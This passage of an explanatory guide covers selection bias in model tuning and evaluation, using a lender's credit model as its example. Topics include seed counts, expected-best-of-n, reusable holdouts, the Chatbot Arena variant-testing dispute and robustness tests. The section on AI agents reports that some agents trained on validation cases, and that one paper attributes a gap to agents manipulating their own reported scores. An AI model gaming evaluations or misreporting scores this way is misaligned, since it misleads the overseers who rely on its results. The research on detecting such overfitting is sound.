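Tuning never gained more than 0.001 in 38.5% of runs. Of the remaining runs, about 60% lost nothing, and about 10% ended up worse than they started. In one of the seven studies, the odds of any loss were about 47% lower with 5,000 cases than with 500. They were about 38% lower when developers repeated five-fold cross-validation five times than when they used a single validation set.

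### Random seeds and the number of trials

A developer can also try many random seeds, although there is no reason to expect any one seed to be better than another. Suppose the lender trains the same configuration with five seeds and gets validation AUCs of 0.796, 0.799, 0.800, 0.803 and 0.807. The mean is 0.801 and the standard deviation is about 0.004. Reporting only the 0.807 would overstate what the configuration usually achieves.

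If a second configuration averages 0.804 over five seeds with the same spread, the difference of 0.003 has a standard error of about 0.0027, so it could easily be due to chance. This calculation accounts only for random variation in training. The lender scored all the models on the same loans, and a different set of loans might have reversed the two configurations' ranking.

The lender may still use the model from the best seed, since one training run can produce a better model than another. But it should count the five seeds as five trials and score the chosen model on loans that were not used to choose it.

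A best score also means little without the number of trials behind it. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the score a developer could expect from the best of n trials, for every n up to the number they ran. For trials with randomly chosen settings, they estimate it as:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum covers every score v in the record, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. Suppose five trials gave AUCs of 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80. For n = 1, the formula gives the mean, 0.78. For n = 2, the five scores get weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the result is 0.788.

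*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the higher score over the ten pairs of different trials gives 0.790. The gap between the two estimates shrinks when the record contains many more trials than n.

The number of tuning trials can determine which method looks best. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a neural network that sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. A developer could expect higher accuracy from logistic regression with fewer than about ten trials, and from the neural network with more.

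The curve requires a record of every trial, because omitting the bad ones inflates the expected best score. Even with a full record, the curve doesn't remove selection bias, because it consists of validation scores.

### Why reused test sets have often held up

Public test sets seem to remain useful for comparing models even after thousands of researchers have used them for years, although choosing the best of 20 settings can inflate a score. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), models scored clearly lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. The same year, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants can see a public ranking throughout but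 the final ranking uses separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results support the rankings more than the scores. The drop in accuracy on the new image sets may not come from tuning, because the new photographs may have been harder. Even so, someone who relied on the old accuracy figure would have overestimated accuracy on the new images.

Several conditions make reuse less harmful:

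- **Many test cases.** Chance errors are then small compared with real improvements.
- **Similar models.** Mania and colleagues proved that the possible bias is smaller when models mostly give the same answers, as in the example with a correlation of 0.78.
- **Many classes.** Feldman and colleagues showed that it is harder to exploit a reused test set when each case has many possible answers.
- **Limited feedback.** Developers see a score, not the test cases and their answers.

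A laboratory with 40 tissue samples and two classes has little of this protection, so the Kaggle and ImageNet results don't contradict Varma and Simon's.

Developers can also limit the feedback they get from held-back data. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which developers submit a model to a program instead of scoring it on the held-back data themselves. The program compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the held-back data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training score, which the developers already know. Otherwise, it returns the score on the held-back data with a little random noise added.

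Suppose the threshold is 0.02. If a model has an AUC of 0.81 on the training loans and 0.80 on the holdout, the program returns 0.81. If the AUCs are 0.90 and 0.80, it returns about 0.80, which warns the developers that the model has overfitted. Each such warning uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone, the lender needs new holdout data. The full method also adds noise to the threshold. This noise hides small improvements, so the method works best with a large holdout.

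### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to the Llama 4 release.

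To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two consistent scores still gains an advantage.

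The size of that advantage is less clear, and Singh and colleagues' simulation can't settle it. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. As a rough check, the intervals for the identical copies are about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high on average. The correlation that reduces the bias on a shared test set is mostly absent here, because each copy faces different voters and opponents.

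The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows companies to test several variants before release. The site marks the published score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Fresh votes are the right remedy, but some of the bias can remain if the site also counts the old votes. If a score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and the site adds 3,000 fresh votes to them, the excess falls to about 5 points. Using only the fresh votes would remove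 it. The site still reports results for unreleased variants only to the company, so outsiders can't count the attempts.

A leaderboard would have some selection bias even if every company submitted one model and tested it once. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score favours luck as well as ability. The top model's score is therefore likely to be too high, especially when many models are almost equally good.

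### Agents that tune against a validation score

AI agents can now run hundreds of tuning trials without a person. Bertran and colleagues tested whether this makes overfitting much worse, using agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight tasks, including census data, images and language modelling. An agent repeatedly changed the training code, trained a model and received its validation score. On all eight tasks, scores on separate data that the agent never used stayed close to the validation scores.

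The researchers suggest that successful strategies are simple enough to describe briefly, and that a brief description can hold little information peculiar to the validation set. They had a second agent summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens (word pieces) and gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent's models matched or came close to the originals in 38 of 41 cases.

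The researchers also told the agents only whether each model beat the best so far, instead of giving its score, and the agents did just as well. Such limited feedback also lets researchers bound the bias. With at most 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 validation cases, the simplest version of the calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that every record-setting model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. A sharper version gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the researchers observed gaps of at most 1.9 points.

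The result was very different when the researchers gave agents the validation cases themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some agents trained on those cases. In 38 of 102 models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. Attempts to reproduce the model from a short summary failed for all 38 and for 6 of the other 64, so such attempts could serve as a check for this kind of overfitting. The main experiments used validation sets of at least 5,000 cases, so a lender shouldn't expect the same protection against overfitting when an agent makes hundreds of attempts on 500 loans.

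*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of agents in machine-learning competitions. It cites earlier experiments in which choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to agents manipulating their own reported scores and to the use of the same validation data for both the search and the final choice. But part of the gap is selection bias, because choosing the entry with the best test score favors entries that scored well on the test data by chance.

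*FML-bench* (2026) calculates a gap by subtracting the improvement on test data from the improvement on validation data. A positive gap suggests overfitting, while a negative one suggests that the test data are harder. A developer who monitors an agent should record the sign of each gap, because averaging the absolute values would mix the two cases.

### Tuning to pass a noise or removal test

The same luck can let a fragile model meet a pass mark. Suppose noise lowers a model's true accuracy by 4 points, the model passes if the measured drop is below 3 points, and the measured drop has a standard error of 0.74 points, as in the earlier test on 1,000 loans. The model will pass about 9% of the time. If the lender tries 20 equally fragile settings with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 84%. Correlated errors would lower that chance, and requiring the whole uncertainty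 interval to lie below the pass mark would lower it much further.

Testing on fresh loans corrects for this kind of luck, but not for a model that has adapted to the test's particular disturbance. If the lender keeps choosing settings that do well under random income errors of £2,000, the model may become better at handling such errors, even on new loans, but it may be no better at handling an applicant who enters monthly instead of annual income. Tuning can also reduce the measured drop in score by making the model ignore income altogether, or by lowering its score on clean data, which leaves less room for the score to fall.

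Feature-removal tests are even easier to satisfy without any real change. Suppose a lender limits how much a model may rely on one feature, and measures that reliance by shuffling the feature's values. For a linear model, shuffling raises the squared error by 2 × weight² × variance, so with a weight and variance of 1, the increase is 2. If the data include three exact copies of the feature, a stronger penalty on large weights tends to spread the weight evenly over all four. If the weights still add up to 1, each is ¼, and shuffling one feature raises the error by only 0.125, even though every prediction on real data is the same as before. Shuffling all four together, so that they stay equal, raises the error by 2 again.

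The remedy is to hold back some disturbances as well as some cases:

1. Someone outside the development team lists realistic disturbances.
2. The developers get part of the list, such as random income errors and missing employers, and may tune against it.
3. The tester keeps the rest, such as monthly incomes, swapped digits and an unusual combination of missing features.
4. After the developers fix all the settings, the tester applies the held-back disturbances to loans that nobody used for tuning.

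The held-back disturbances may be harder than the known ones, so the tester should also run them on the model as it was before tuning. Suppose tuning cut the average drop on the known disturbances from 3.0 points to 1.5, but only from 4.1 to 4.0 on the held-back ones. The developers have then mostly learned to pass the known test. If they use these results to change the model again, the held-back disturbances become known, and the tester needs new ones for the next version.

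### What the record can correct

A reviewer with a complete record can start by counting the trials. If the lender tried 40 settings on 10,000 validation loans and the best was about 90% accurate, the standard error is 0.3 points and the expected excess is at most about 0.65 points. A reported gain of 3 points is then mostly real, while a gain of 0.4 points could be entirely luck.

If the record also contains every setting's prediction for every validation loan, the reviewer can estimate the excess more precisely. They draw a bootstrap sample of the loans, as they did for the AUC interval, and find the setting that scores best on it. They then score that setting on the loans missing from the sample. The average gap between the two scores over many repeats estimates the excess and allows for the correlation between settings. This works best if the developer fixed the list of settings in advance.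 If an analyst studied the first ten results before choosing the eleventh setting, the list depends on the validation loans, and resampling them doesn't correct for that dependence.

The record can also show which scores are still sound. In the first example, the manager raised the refusal cutoff in response to the final test results, so the test loans could no longer give an unbiased estimate of accuracy at the new cutoff. The AUC on those loans is still sound, provided nobody changed anything else after seeing the results.

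| Problem | What the record allows | Is fresh data necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic search chose the best of 60 settings | Estimate the excess, or repeat the search with nested cross-validation | No, but fresh data give a simpler check |
| The lender reported only the best of five seeds | Report the mean and spread of all five | No |
| An analyst changed features after reading the test results | Find the last version from before the analyst saw them | Yes, for the new version |
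| Someone deleted failed trials | Show that run numbers are missing | Yes |
| Developers tuned the model to pass a known noise test | Show how many attempts they made | Yes, with disturbances they haven't seen |

Nested cross-validation can repeat an automatic search because a program can follow the same rules in every round, but it can't repeat an analyst's judgement because the analyst will remember the loans they have already studied.

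The lender is slow to get fresh data because each loan's outcome takes a year to learn. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, it needs about 3,500 loans with known outcomes. It should therefore set some loans aside before tuning begins and log every use of them.
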